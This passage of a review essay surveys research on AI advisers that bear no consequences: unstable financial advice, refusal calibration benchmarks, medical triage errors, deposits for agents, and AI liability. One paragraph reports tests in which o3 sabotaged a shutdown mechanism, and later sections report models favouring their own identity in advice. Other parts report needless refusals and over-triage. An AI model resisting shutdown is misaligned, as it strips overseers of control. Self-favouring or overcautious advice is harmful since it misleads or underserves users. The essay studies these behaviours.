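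By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. The standard depends on how strongly each model thinks a client's true attitude to risk should affect the advice. The researchers inferred this, perhaps wrongly, from the model's answers when they told it that the risk question was very reliable. The ratio falls to between 1.1 and 1.5 if clients' answers to that question are much more reliable than the surveys suggest (ρ = 0.8).

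### Instructions, warnings and questions

Lo's main complaint about AI advisers is that they have no fiduciary duty. Bakshi and colleagues tested models on 100 households with an instruction saying that they had this duty and must act in the client's best interest. For every model, the average change in advice between the two answers stayed within about a point and a half of its level without the instruction. The instruction imposed no penalty, so this did not test fiduciary duty itself, but it does show that a model given the wording of the duty may still give the same unstable advice.

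Warning the models that people often change their answers made the advice steadier, but it also raised the average share of stocks recommended to people who had said they would take no financial risk, from 4% to 22%. If these clients meant what they said, the advice overrode their wishes.

Asking the client about a changed answer worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the client's latest answer differed from the previous one by one level. When the models gave advice without asking about the change, the recommended share moved by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser asked and the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, the share moved by 1.9 points. When the client replied that the change was deliberate, the share moved slightly more than it had without the question, so asking did not make the models ignore real changes of mind.

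Bakshi and colleagues call this a best case, because they supplied the question and the replies were unambiguous. In the main experiment, the models could not ask anything because they were told to reply only with a number in a fixed format. The test therefore shows that models can use a clear reply, but does not show that they would ask for one. As the theory predicts, an adviser with no reason to make an effort may well not ask the question.

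### Willingness and capacity

Advisers usually distinguish a client's willingness to take risk from her capacity to absorb a loss. It is up to the client to say how willing she is, while her capacity depends on facts such as her income, her savings and how soon she will need the money. The woman considering the bakery might sincerely call herself a risk-taker, but her family would still be in trouble if it lost most of its savings, so the advice should not rest on her willingness alone.

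Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested how far models take both into account. They invented 1,000 clients whose characteristics varied almost independently, so a client could be young and rich but unwilling to take risks. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 built each client a portfolio from 20 investment products. The researchers then fitted simpler statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

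They use the term "heuristic collapse" for a decision that should depend on many factors but in practice depends on one or two. To measure it, they square each characteristic's share of the predictive weight and add up the squares. With ten characteristics of equal weight, the index is 0.1. If one characteristic has 88% of the weight, it alone contributes 0.77. For GPT-4o's stock recommendations, the index was 0.78.

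Most of the models gave declared risk tolerance between 57% and 88% of the weight, recommending stocks to bold clients and bonds to timid ones, and gave income very little. The full GPT-5.4 gave more weight to age and to how long the client planned to invest. Web search spread the weight more evenly in some respects, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios for different clients more alike.

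Ross and Lo argue that a rule that nearly ignores income cannot meet the legal standard for investment advice, whatever the right portfolio is. That seems correct, although their method may overstate the problem for ordinary users. Real clients' attitudes tend to correlate with their circumstances, so a model that follows their attitudes will partly follow their circumstances too. The models that Bakshi and colleagues tested also limited older clients' risk. At the top of the scale, they recommended holding about 85% in stocks to clients under 40 and about 55% to those over 60.

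Models may be worst at using information about what a household owns and owes. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, gave leading models the same portfolio problem in the languages of 21 countries. The models did not account for the household's balance sheet even when the question stated it. Their explanations mentioned local conditions, but their advice hardly differed between countries.

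### Indifference or a shortcut

Heuristic collapse looks much like what one would expect from an adviser who does not care about the result. An adviser who shared the client's losses would want to know whether she could survive them before recommending 80% in stocks, while one who lost nothing could take her word for it without asking further.

But the human advisers in these experiments had nothing at stake either, because their clients were fictional, and they made a different mistake by basing their advice too much on their own finances and attitudes to risk. In Baeckström and Matkovskyy's survey, advisers who held more stocks were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients, and their real clients also tended to hold more stocks. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024) found that professionals' recommendations to fictional investors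 partly depended on the professionals' own income and risk aversion. The Canadian advisers similarly put very different clients into portfolios like their own.

If having no stake were enough to cause heuristic collapse, these advisers should have shown more of it. They may have relied on habits formed with real clients, who can complain or leave, so the comparison isn't perfect. But differences between models also suggest that having no stake isn't enough. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5.4 had a stake in the advice, yet GPT-5.4 took more of the client's situation into account. The detailed prompt in Choukhmane and colleagues' study also improved the advice without giving the model any stake in it.

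A learned shortcut is the more likely explanation. Banks' risk questionnaires and popular investing guides often match timid people with bonds and bold people with stocks, and models have probably learned from many of them. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that models' recommendations follow ordinary retail advice rather than academic finance. Clients' approval may strengthen the habit, since a client who has just said she wants no risk is unlikely to object to a portfolio without stocks.

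Models' lack of a stake could still explain why the shortcut has lasted. A bold client with no cash reserves may have to sell her stocks after a crash to pay the rent. If nobody tells the developer, nothing in training discourages the model from giving similar clients the same advice. But human advisers have also kept projecting their own preferences onto clients, even though they sometimes hear from clients who have lost money.

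### Models' own choices under risk

Human advisers' own attitudes to risk affect their advice, so researchers have looked for something similar in models. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three models from 2024 imagine that they were individual investors and complete a stockbroker's questionnaire 100 times each. GPT-4o had the highest average risk score, at 24.7, compared with 20.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19.7 for Llama 3.1. But the assigned role affected the scores far more than the choice of model did. The averages fell to between 9 and 11 when the researchers told the models to answer as risk-averse people, and rose to between 34 and 39 when they told them to answer as risk-seeking people.

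In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six newer models play poker. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to bet in about 45% of hands, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 18% to 23%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between. They then raised the compulsory bets twentyfold without giving the models more chips. Claude became much more cautious, GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini hardly changed. None of the models had anything real to lose, so a lack of consequences evidently does not make them all take more risk or all take less.

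It is unclear whether a model's own attitude to risk carries over into its advice, as a human adviser's does. OpenAI's models favored more risk than Google's in the questionnaire, the poker games and Baeckström and Matkovskyy's first comparison. But when Choukhmane and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash messages from ordinary people, the two models' advice implied almost the same aversion to risk. These studies used different versions of the models, and none compared a model's choices in a game with the same version's recommendations to a client.

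## Does the caution of AI advice match the danger?

An adviser who shares the consequences of his advice has reason to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. He may guess whether a film is worth seeing, but he will want to be nearly certain that mushrooms are safe if he is going to eat them too. A language model doesn't share the consequences, but training could still have given it the same habit. Researchers can test for it by checking whether models hold back more often when a wrong answer would do more harm.

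Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive a rule for how sure an adviser should be before he answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and a needless refusal loses C points because the user has to find help elsewhere. If the adviser's answer has probability p of being right, he expects p − (1 − p)L from giving it and −C from refusing. Answering is at least as good as refusing when

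p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

If the harm from refusing to answer, C, is 2, an adviser should be at least 50% sure before answering when a mistake has a harm of 5, and about 86% sure when it has a harm of 20. A needless refusal does more harm to someone who cannot reach or afford a professional. If C is 8 for such a user, the 86% threshold falls to 57%.

The rule assumes that the question has an answer, but some questions have none because they leave out an essential fact or rest on a false premise. Lei and colleagues award 1 point for refusing such a question, and they count asking for the missing fact as a refusal. If there is a one in ten chance that a question with a cost of 5 has no answer, the adviser should be 55% sure before answering, instead of 50%.

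### Putting a price on mistakes

UtilityBench contains 15,000 questions. Half come from 17 existing tests in subjects such as medicine, law and coding, and the other half have no good answer. To estimate how harmful a mistake on each would be, Lei and colleagues showed AI models four questions at a time. The models picked the questions where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm if an ordinary adult relied on it. Two models judged each set, and others joined in when the first two disagreed. The researchers then converted the judgements on 18,750 sets into a harm score for each question, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

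These comparisons determine only the ratios between penalties. Lei and colleagues set the median penalty at 2, citing evidence that people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. If they had set it at 4, a question with a penalty of 5 would have a penalty of 10, and the rule would require 73% confidence instead of 50%. UtilityBench is therefore better at showing whether a model is more careful with dangerous questions than at showing whether it is careful enough.

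The harm estimates are also opinions, since nobody observed what happened to people who relied on wrong answers. When 25 graduate students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions, their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the AI models' ranking. This shows broad agreement about which mistakes are dangerous, although both rankings could be wrong about the same ones.

### More right answers, no better judgement

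The table shows four of the 20 models that Lei and colleagues tested, with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The overall score runs from 0, the worst possible result on these questions, to 1, the best.

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
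| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave more correct answers than any other model, but it scored slightly below the older GPT-5 because it also answered many questions it should have refused. One such question described a woman with trembling hands, gave no diagnosis, and asked which of four drugs was best. GPT-5.6 Sol chose propranolol, while Gemini 3.6 Flash said it could not answer. But Gemini also refused to define hearsay, and to say what two drinks had in common even though the question described both as cocktails.

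Half of the questions have no good answer, so the benchmark favours models that refuse readily. Such questions are fairly realistic, because people seeking advice often leave out something essential, as the woman does if she asks about the bakery without mentioning the lease.

Lei and colleagues also compared these two models across subjects, ranked by how serious a mistake would be. A needless refusal loses 2 points in every subject, so a model that became more careful as the danger grew should lose more points to needless refusals in the dangerous subjects. Neither model showed a comparable increase. Lei and colleagues conclude that each has a fairly stable tendency to answer or refuse, which helps GPT-5.6 Sol, the bolder model, where mistakes are minor and Gemini, the more cautious one, where they are serious. This is the most direct evidence that a model's caution does not rise with the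 danger, but it covers only two models, and the subjects may differ in difficulty as well as danger.

More reasoning did not reliably help. Lei and colleagues found that letting four models reason at length before answering raised the share of answerable questions they got right by 7 to 18 percentage points, but lowered the share of unanswerable ones they refused by 9 to 24 points. The overall score rose by 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna, hardly changed for two other models, and fell by 0.06 for MiMo V2.5.

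The researchers then tried two instructions. The first told the model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident, which raised all four models' scores by 0.07 to 0.13. The second told it to consider what would happen if its answer was wrong, and to be helpful when little was at stake and cautious when a lot was. This is about as close as an instruction can come to telling a model to act as if it had a stake. The second instruction worked better than the first for DeepSeek V4 Flash and slightly worse for MiMo V2.5, and did almost nothing for Qwen 3.7 Plus or GPT-5.6 Luna. However, the models answered without extended reasoning, which they may need to weigh consequences.

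### Confidence and the decision to answer

To follow the rule, a model has to roughly estimate how likely it is to be right and act on that estimate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models can do both. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and measured how confident each model was in its choice. Then they repeated the questions and let the models decline to answer. The models tended to decline when their confidence in the first round had been low, and confidence had about ten times as much effect as the other factors the researchers tested.

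To check that low confidence caused the refusals, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity while it was answering. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence made it decline less often, and adding the opposite pattern made it decline more often. They also told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and found that the models used their confidence to follow the instruction.

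Models may therefore be able to adjust their caution but not usually do so when more is at stake. They used their own threshold when they could decline freely, and the researchers gave them one in the last experiment, but neither task required them to judge how much harm a mistake would do. The UtilityBench instruction left them to judge that for each question, which seems to be harder. Training that rewards guessing does little to teach models to make that judgment.

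A company can also set the threshold itself. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that give a probability for each level of medical urgency instead of written advice. With an error margin of 5%, the best model could decide whether or not there was an emergency for about half of users. A clinic could choose a stricter margin, but the model would then decide fewer cases.

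### Emergencies and minor complaints

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and within weeks the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using the tool for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how well the tool performs triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care.

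In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and another that added measurements such as blood tests. They presented each of these 60 cases in 16 variants that changed the patient's race or gender, added an obstacle to getting care, or had a relative play down the symptoms. For each of the 960 requests, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately. Three physicians had already set the correct answers from clinical guidelines.

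In the cases the physicians considered emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%). It also sent people to a doctor in roughly 65% of the cases where they could have stayed at home, DHInsights reports. It did best on cases of intermediate urgency.

A careful adviser will send some people to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a wasted trip, an adviser should send anyone whose chance of having an emergency is above 1 in 21. Of people right at that threshold, 20 in 21 will not have an emergency. So a high rate of false alarms does not by itself show bad judgement, although the physicians presumably allowed for this when they set the answers. ChatGPT Health's results are harder to defend because it overrated the urgency of minor complaints but also underrated the urgency of some emergencies, which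 excessive caution would not explain.

Adding measurements to the symptoms cut the system's over-triage of minor complaints from 95% to 34%. Measurements did not help in emergencies, where under-triage was slightly higher with them (56%) than without them (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one asthma case, the system identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then reasoned that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

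ChatGPT Health is also supposed to display a link to a US crisis line when a user is at high risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with seven scenarios, each with and without measurements, and the link appeared in four of the 14 cases. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a person who had suicidal thoughts but had not identified a method. In three other scenarios the person had identified a method, and the link appeared in one of those six cases. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, described the alerts as inverted relative to risk. Seven scenarios are too few to show whether the alerts are inverted or erratic, but neither pattern would protect the people in most danger.

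### Objections and later tests

The peer review file published with the study contains several objections. The 64 emergency responses came from just four cases covering two conditions, asthma and ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. One reviewer added that race, gender and most of the other details hardly affected the advice, so the 960 requests were not really 960 separate tests.

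In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across these and the first 64 responses, it missed about one emergency in six. Either figure depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. The results suggest that the model recognises an emergency when the signs are classic but may miss one that is still developing.

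Reviewers also doubted that real patients write such orderly messages or ask for one of four letters in reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that incomplete messages were unlikely to improve performance, so the measured error rates were probably a lower bound.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format matters by giving the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the original format, 17% of the models' responses to the four emergency cases advised less urgent care than the patient needed. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When they kept the patient's words but asked for a single-letter answer, it fell to 21%.

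Much of the difference between the last two figures probably comes from scoring. Every free answer that counted as a failure recommended seeing a doctor the same day, and many also told the patient to go to hospital if a reading was high or the symptoms returned. The four-letter scale has no option for such advice. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case without measurements was an emergency, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The claim that it is a lower bound also looks doubtful, because the effect of a patient's own wording depended on how the model had to reply.

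Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region, so their results do not show whether it has improved. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reported in June that GPT-5.5 Instant, the free default model, performed about as well as OpenAI's frontier models on the company's own health evaluations, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle these cases.

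Other chatbots overstate the urgency more consistently when the problem is psychiatric. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 cases and found that they under-triaged only 5.5% of emergencies. In 763 of their 786 mistakes, the chatbots recommended care that was too urgent. They did worst on people who needed an assessment within a week, triaging only about 20% of them correctly. In the 23 emergencies they missed, the chatbots often recognised that someone was deteriorating badly, but recommended waiting a day or two because the person was not actively suicidal or violent. ChatGPT Health reasoned similarly about asthma.

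Users could not have relied on the model's stated confidence in either study. The psychiatric chatbots nearly always reported high confidence, including for all 23 emergencies they missed. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% when its answer was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for case difficulty.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

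In all of these tests, the researchers wrote the messages. Bean and colleagues (2026) instead ran a randomised trial with members of the public, which the hospital physician Sumant Ranji summarises in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Participants read a common medical scenario and decided whether and where to seek care. Some used a language model, while others used whatever resources they normally would.

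The models assessed the scenarios accurately when they received them directly, but were much less accurate when participants described them. Some participants left out important information or misunderstood the model's first reply. The models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term, or gave different advice about similar symptoms. Even a model with perfectly judged caution would fail a patient who doesn't mention the key symptom, unless it prompts the patient for it. According to Ranji, learning to diagnose from incomplete information is a central part of a clinician's training.

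### The same danger in different words

A careful adviser should give the same advice whether a treatment is described as having a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, wording each decision both ways at four levels of probability. The models could recommend the action, advise against it or say they were uncertain.

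The models changed their recommendation with the wording in 32% of pairs. Only 0.6% of pairs switched between "yes" and "no", and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". Most commonly, a model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and "no" when given the chance of failure. The wording affected the models' risk ratings most when success was unlikely. GPT-4o-mini was by far the least stable, changing its recommendation in 63% of pairs, compared with 22% to 33% for the other six models.

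So a model's caution can depend on how a worried or hopeful user describes the odds. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by converting every probability to one standard form before the model gave its advice. In a smaller test with three models, this cut the rate of changes from 34% to 7%.

Models may also favour doing nothing. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with members of the US public on moral dilemmas and found that the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Advice to do nothing can look cautious even when waiting is the dangerous choice, as it would be for the patient with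 asthma.

An appendix to *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) reports an experiment in which 14 models chose between two actions in 100 everyday dilemmas, once with a sentence about the bad result of each action and once without. In one dilemma, a teacher has seen a friend and colleague bullying students. If the teacher stays silent, the bullying gets worse and the teacher is eventually dismissed, but reporting it ends the friendship.

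The models made the same choice both times in 73% to 97% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. This doesn't necessarily mean they ignored the consequences, because both actions had a bad result, and a sensible adviser could often have foreseen those results from the dilemma alone. Shafiei and colleagues designed the study to measure demographic bias and didn't vary how serious the consequences were. A better test of caution would keep the dilemma the same and make one of the results steadily worse.

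### What a penalty would change

Most of the evidence suggests that models are cautious in the wrong places, although the psychiatric chatbots do seem simply too cautious, at least by the physicians' standard. If a model is simply too cautious or too reckless, a developer can correct it by penalising one kind of mistake more heavily. But a heavier penalty for missed emergencies would probably make ChatGPT Health send more people with sore throats to hospital, along with more asthma patients. To help the asthma patients without alarming people with sore throats, it has to get better at telling the two groups apart.

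Better instructions can help models match their caution to the danger, even without giving them a stake in the outcome. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how urgently the patient needed to see a doctor, GPT-5.3 Instant judged 90% of the cases correctly and GPT-5.4 judged 88%, the two highest results in the study. The researchers ran this test only once.

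Having a stake could still affect how hard an adviser tries to find things out, since in theory an adviser with nothing to gain won't make the effort. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 60% of the free-form answers made the advice depend on something the patient could check or report, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. Questions appeared in 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers but only 17% of Claude Opus's, although none of the models tested had anything to gain from the reply.

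## Can a model be given a stake of its own?

The most literal remedy for an adviser with nothing to lose is to give it a stake in its advice. A user can tell the model that it will gain or suffer depending on its answer. The company or person operating a model can put up money and forfeit it if the model behaves badly. Or a developer could build a model that looks after its own interests, so that rewards and penalties affect it roughly as they affect people.

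### Promises and threats in the prompt

*Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that offering a model a tip or threatening it generally had no significant effect on its accuracy on difficult questions from two standard tests. Particular wordings helped or hurt on individual questions, but it was hard to know in advance which they would do. Many users believe that tips and threats make a model work harder, and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had said earlier in 2025 that models tend to do better under threat. *Prompting Science Report 1*, by the same researchers, had already found that politeness towards a model sometimes improved its answers and sometimes made them worse.

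These were exam questions, and an offer of money can't help a model answer a question that is beyond its ability. A stated stake might have more influence on a choice between two goals. Keeling, Street and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024). They told models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but said that the best-scoring option would cause the model pain, or that a lower-scoring one would give it pleasure. In at least one version of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mostly gave up the points once the stated pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the painful option however mild the stated pain was. Models are trained on a great deal of writing in which people avoid pain, so they could make these choices without feeling anything.

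*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Telling a model that it has something to lose can therefore change its behaviour, but the change may protect the model without helping the user.

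A sentence in a prompt also lacks the main feature of a stake, because it doesn't depend on the result. Suppose the woman with the bakery tells the model that it will lose $60,000 too if the business fails. The model receives the same words whether its advice is good or bad, and nothing happens to it two years later. The sentence may make the reply more cautious, because people risking their own money tend to write cautiously. But she could get the same effect by asking for caution, and the sentence gives the model no more information about the lease.

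### Deposits that an agent can forfeit

Money can at least be tied to outcomes. Some AI agents (models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) now sell services and handle payments online. A marketplace can require each agent to post a deposit, which the marketplace confiscates if the agent cheats. On blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, this is called staking and slashing.

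*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can abandon a bad reputation by starting again under a new name. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money clients entrusted to it. A better reputation brings more business, which makes honest work more valuable but also gives the agent more to steal.

Suppose an agent handles $10,000 in each period, earns a 6% fee and could steal 70%. If it values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents now, an endless series of $600 fees is worth $6,000 to it, and theft is worth $7,000. At 95 cents, the fees are worth $12,000, which is more than it could gain by stealing. At 90 cents, a better reputation makes theft more tempting, because every extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to the value of theft and only 60 cents to the value of honest work.

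A deposit of 20% corrects this. The agent now forfeits $2,000 if it steals, so theft is worth $5,000. If tying up the deposit costs it 3% a period, or $60, honest work is worth $5,400. (These sums leave out the cost of starting again and what the agent could earn under its new name, which are both part of the full model.)

However, the agent forfeits a deposit only once, whereas an honest agent pays for tying it up in every period. Suppose that cost is 7.5% and the agent values each period at 95% of the last. An extra $1,000 of deposit then costs an honest agent $75 a period, which is worth $1,500 over its whole future, while a thief loses $1,000. For an agent that would steal again after each restart, Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit strengthens the temptation when

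a > 1 − β and v > βv₀ / (a − (1 − β))

Here a is the cost per period of tying up a dollar, β is today's value of a dollar received next period, v is the agent's current business and v₀ is the business a newcomer gets. If a is 0.075 and β is 0.95, the agent must handle more than 38 times as much business as a newcomer. The formula applies when reputations change very slowly.

This objection to deposits is weaker than it first appears. The condition holds only if the money could earn a higher return elsewhere than the agent's discount rate, which is unusual. Gatta and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, raising the deposit never makes theft more profitable than honesty if honesty was more profitable before. It only narrows honesty's advantage. They assume that the fee always exceeds the cost of the deposit, and suggest that a marketplace could defeat its own purpose by demanding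 a deposit so large that this is no longer true.

For advice, the deposit's effect on effort matters more. Gatta and colleagues find that raising the required deposit never makes an honest agent work harder and may make the agent work less hard. The deposit grows with the agent's business, so each additional client is worth less and the agent has less reason to earn a better reputation through good work. Economic theory suggests that an adviser with no stake is more likely to be lazy than dishonest. A deposit against theft could leave such an adviser honest but even less thorough.

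Bad advice is also harder to police than theft. A marketplace can tell when clients' money has disappeared, but the bakery's failure does not show that the advice to invest was bad. If an agent lost its deposit after every failure, it would recommend against every project, as would an adviser fined only for failures. To avoid that, someone has to judge whether the advice was sound given what the agent knew, and how well the deposit works depends on the quality of that judgment.

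### Who loses the money

If an operator puts up a $5,000 deposit to back a model's advice about a bakery and then forfeits the deposit, the operator loses the money. The model's parameters don't change, and other copies of it keep giving the same advice to other families. If the operator replaces the model the next day, the one that gave the advice is no longer there to be corrected.

The deposit can still do some good, because an operator who keeps losing deposits has reason to switch to a better model or pay for better training. But the stake then belongs to the operator rather than the model, just as it would belong to developers if they had to buy insurance against bad advice, and it works only if the operator can't escape it. Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a cheat to start again under a new name generally deters cheating better than lowering its rating under the old name, because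 the cheat loses its whole track record. The deterrent weakens if a new name is easy to get and a new record is quick to build.

Arbel and colleagues use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to show why it is difficult to punish the right agent. Everyone blames Anna for whatever either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets her way, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. Whether a penalty works depends on whose goals it obstructs, which is hard to know with copies of a model. Two copies with different instructions may have different goals, and if copies share a goal, it may not matter to them which one is punished.

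### Should developers build in self-interest?

A financial penalty would affect the model itself if the model cared about its own money, but *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains why this plan is doubtful. The law usually keeps human agents loyal by appealing to their self-interest. A manager who owns shares gains when the shareholders do, and a trustee who betrays a client can expect a lawsuit. An AI agent pursues the goals its training and instructions have given it. If those goals don't include money, a bonus gives it no reason to change.

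A developer could try to give an agent self-interest, but Kolt warns that this might make the agent's goals harder to align with its user's. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program made to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. The neighbour who is moving abroad has no reason to mislead the woman. If he needed money, he might well be more careful, but he would also have a reason to listen if the broker offered him a share of the commission.

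Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense lacks the motivation to do his job, but an AI customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case lacks competence. The financial tests support his point, since better instructions improved the models' advice without giving the models a stake.

Arbel and colleagues take the opposite view, at least for agents that work for long periods with little supervision. They compare an AI agent to a shop employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It may be right to hold the employer liable, but the employer often could not have known of the plan, while the employee knew and could have stopped. AI agents likewise make many decisions that no person reviews, so penalties on users and developers alone will miss many of them. An agent does not need feelings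 to respond to a penalty. If a fine would leave it with less money to pursue its goal, a competent agent will avoid the fine.

One proposal is to create a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. It would hold the money and computing power those systems need, and anyone it harmed could sue it. The AI in charge would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since any other might waste the assets or incur a lawsuit. Corporations whose AI chose badly would go bankrupt. Owners would stand to lose their investment, and courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud.

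This argument is stronger for an agent that runs a warehouse than for one that gives advice. The warehouse agent will need stock and computing power tomorrow, so losing them would obstruct its work. A chatbot finishes its task when it answers the question about the bakery, so it has no later project that would suffer if a court judgment took its money two years later.

If an AI-run advisory firm lasted for decades, its managers would want to avoid lawsuits. But advice that would survive a lawsuit is not always good. A family that loses its savings on a reasonable but mistaken recommendation may have no claim, and fear of claims can make a firm too cautious. Arbel and colleagues also mention that owners might reward the AI by letting it spend some of the firm's assets on its own goals. An adviser paid this way would have the conflict of interest that Oliver describes.

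Bankruptcy has the advantage of removing bad advisers whether or not they care about money. This is the filter Taleb and Sandis want. It would work less well on models than on people, because the same model could run a thousand firms, and the failure of one would leave it running the other 999. To filter it out, users would have to notice that the failed firms had all used it.

### Signs of self-preference in advice

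Nobody has tested how a model with its own money advises people, but there is evidence that models favour whichever model they identify as. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments on eight models. In one, they gave GPT-4o a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to put either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. On ChatGPT's public website, 98% of its answers favoured GPT. When the researchers used OpenAI's interface for programmers, where nothing told the model which one it was, the preference disappeared. It returned when they told the model it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they told it it was Gemini.

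They then asked for advice while posing as executives and a hospital representative. One request was about a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed the other. The remaining two were about security software and a medical chatbot, each built on one of the models. The table gives GPT-4o's average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| What GPT-4o rated | Told it is ChatGPT: GPT option | Told it is ChatGPT: Gemini option | Told it is Gemini: GPT option | Told it is Gemini: Gemini option |
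|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| Security software | 5.74 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Safety of medical chatbot | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.12 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons. Telling them to be neutral barely helped. Most of the differences were less than a quarter of a point, which would rarely change a decision about a strong candidate but could decide between closely matched ones. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

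The models gained nothing from these ratings, and they switched sides when the researchers changed one line of text, so this is not the kind of self-interest that would make a fine effective. But it suggests that if a developer gave a model interests to protect, they would add to an existing bias. Even without such interests, a hospital that asks a chatbot whether to buy a product built on the same model should get a second opinion.

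Models may also have a related bias in favour of AI in general. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models 100 questions about investments, studies, careers and start-ups, requesting five recommendations for each. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list for studies and start-ups, 61% of those for careers and 41% of those for investments. These figures don't prove bias, since AI may often be a good choice and nobody knows how often it should appear.

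In a firmer test, Trabelsi and colleagues had the models estimate pay for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 similar jobs outside AI, using US government records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In a subset of 495 matched pairs, the AI jobs actually paid 2.7% more, but changing only the job title from an ordinary one to an AI one raised the models' estimates by 10.2%. A student who relied on such estimates to choose a degree would expect too large a pay advantage from choosing AI.

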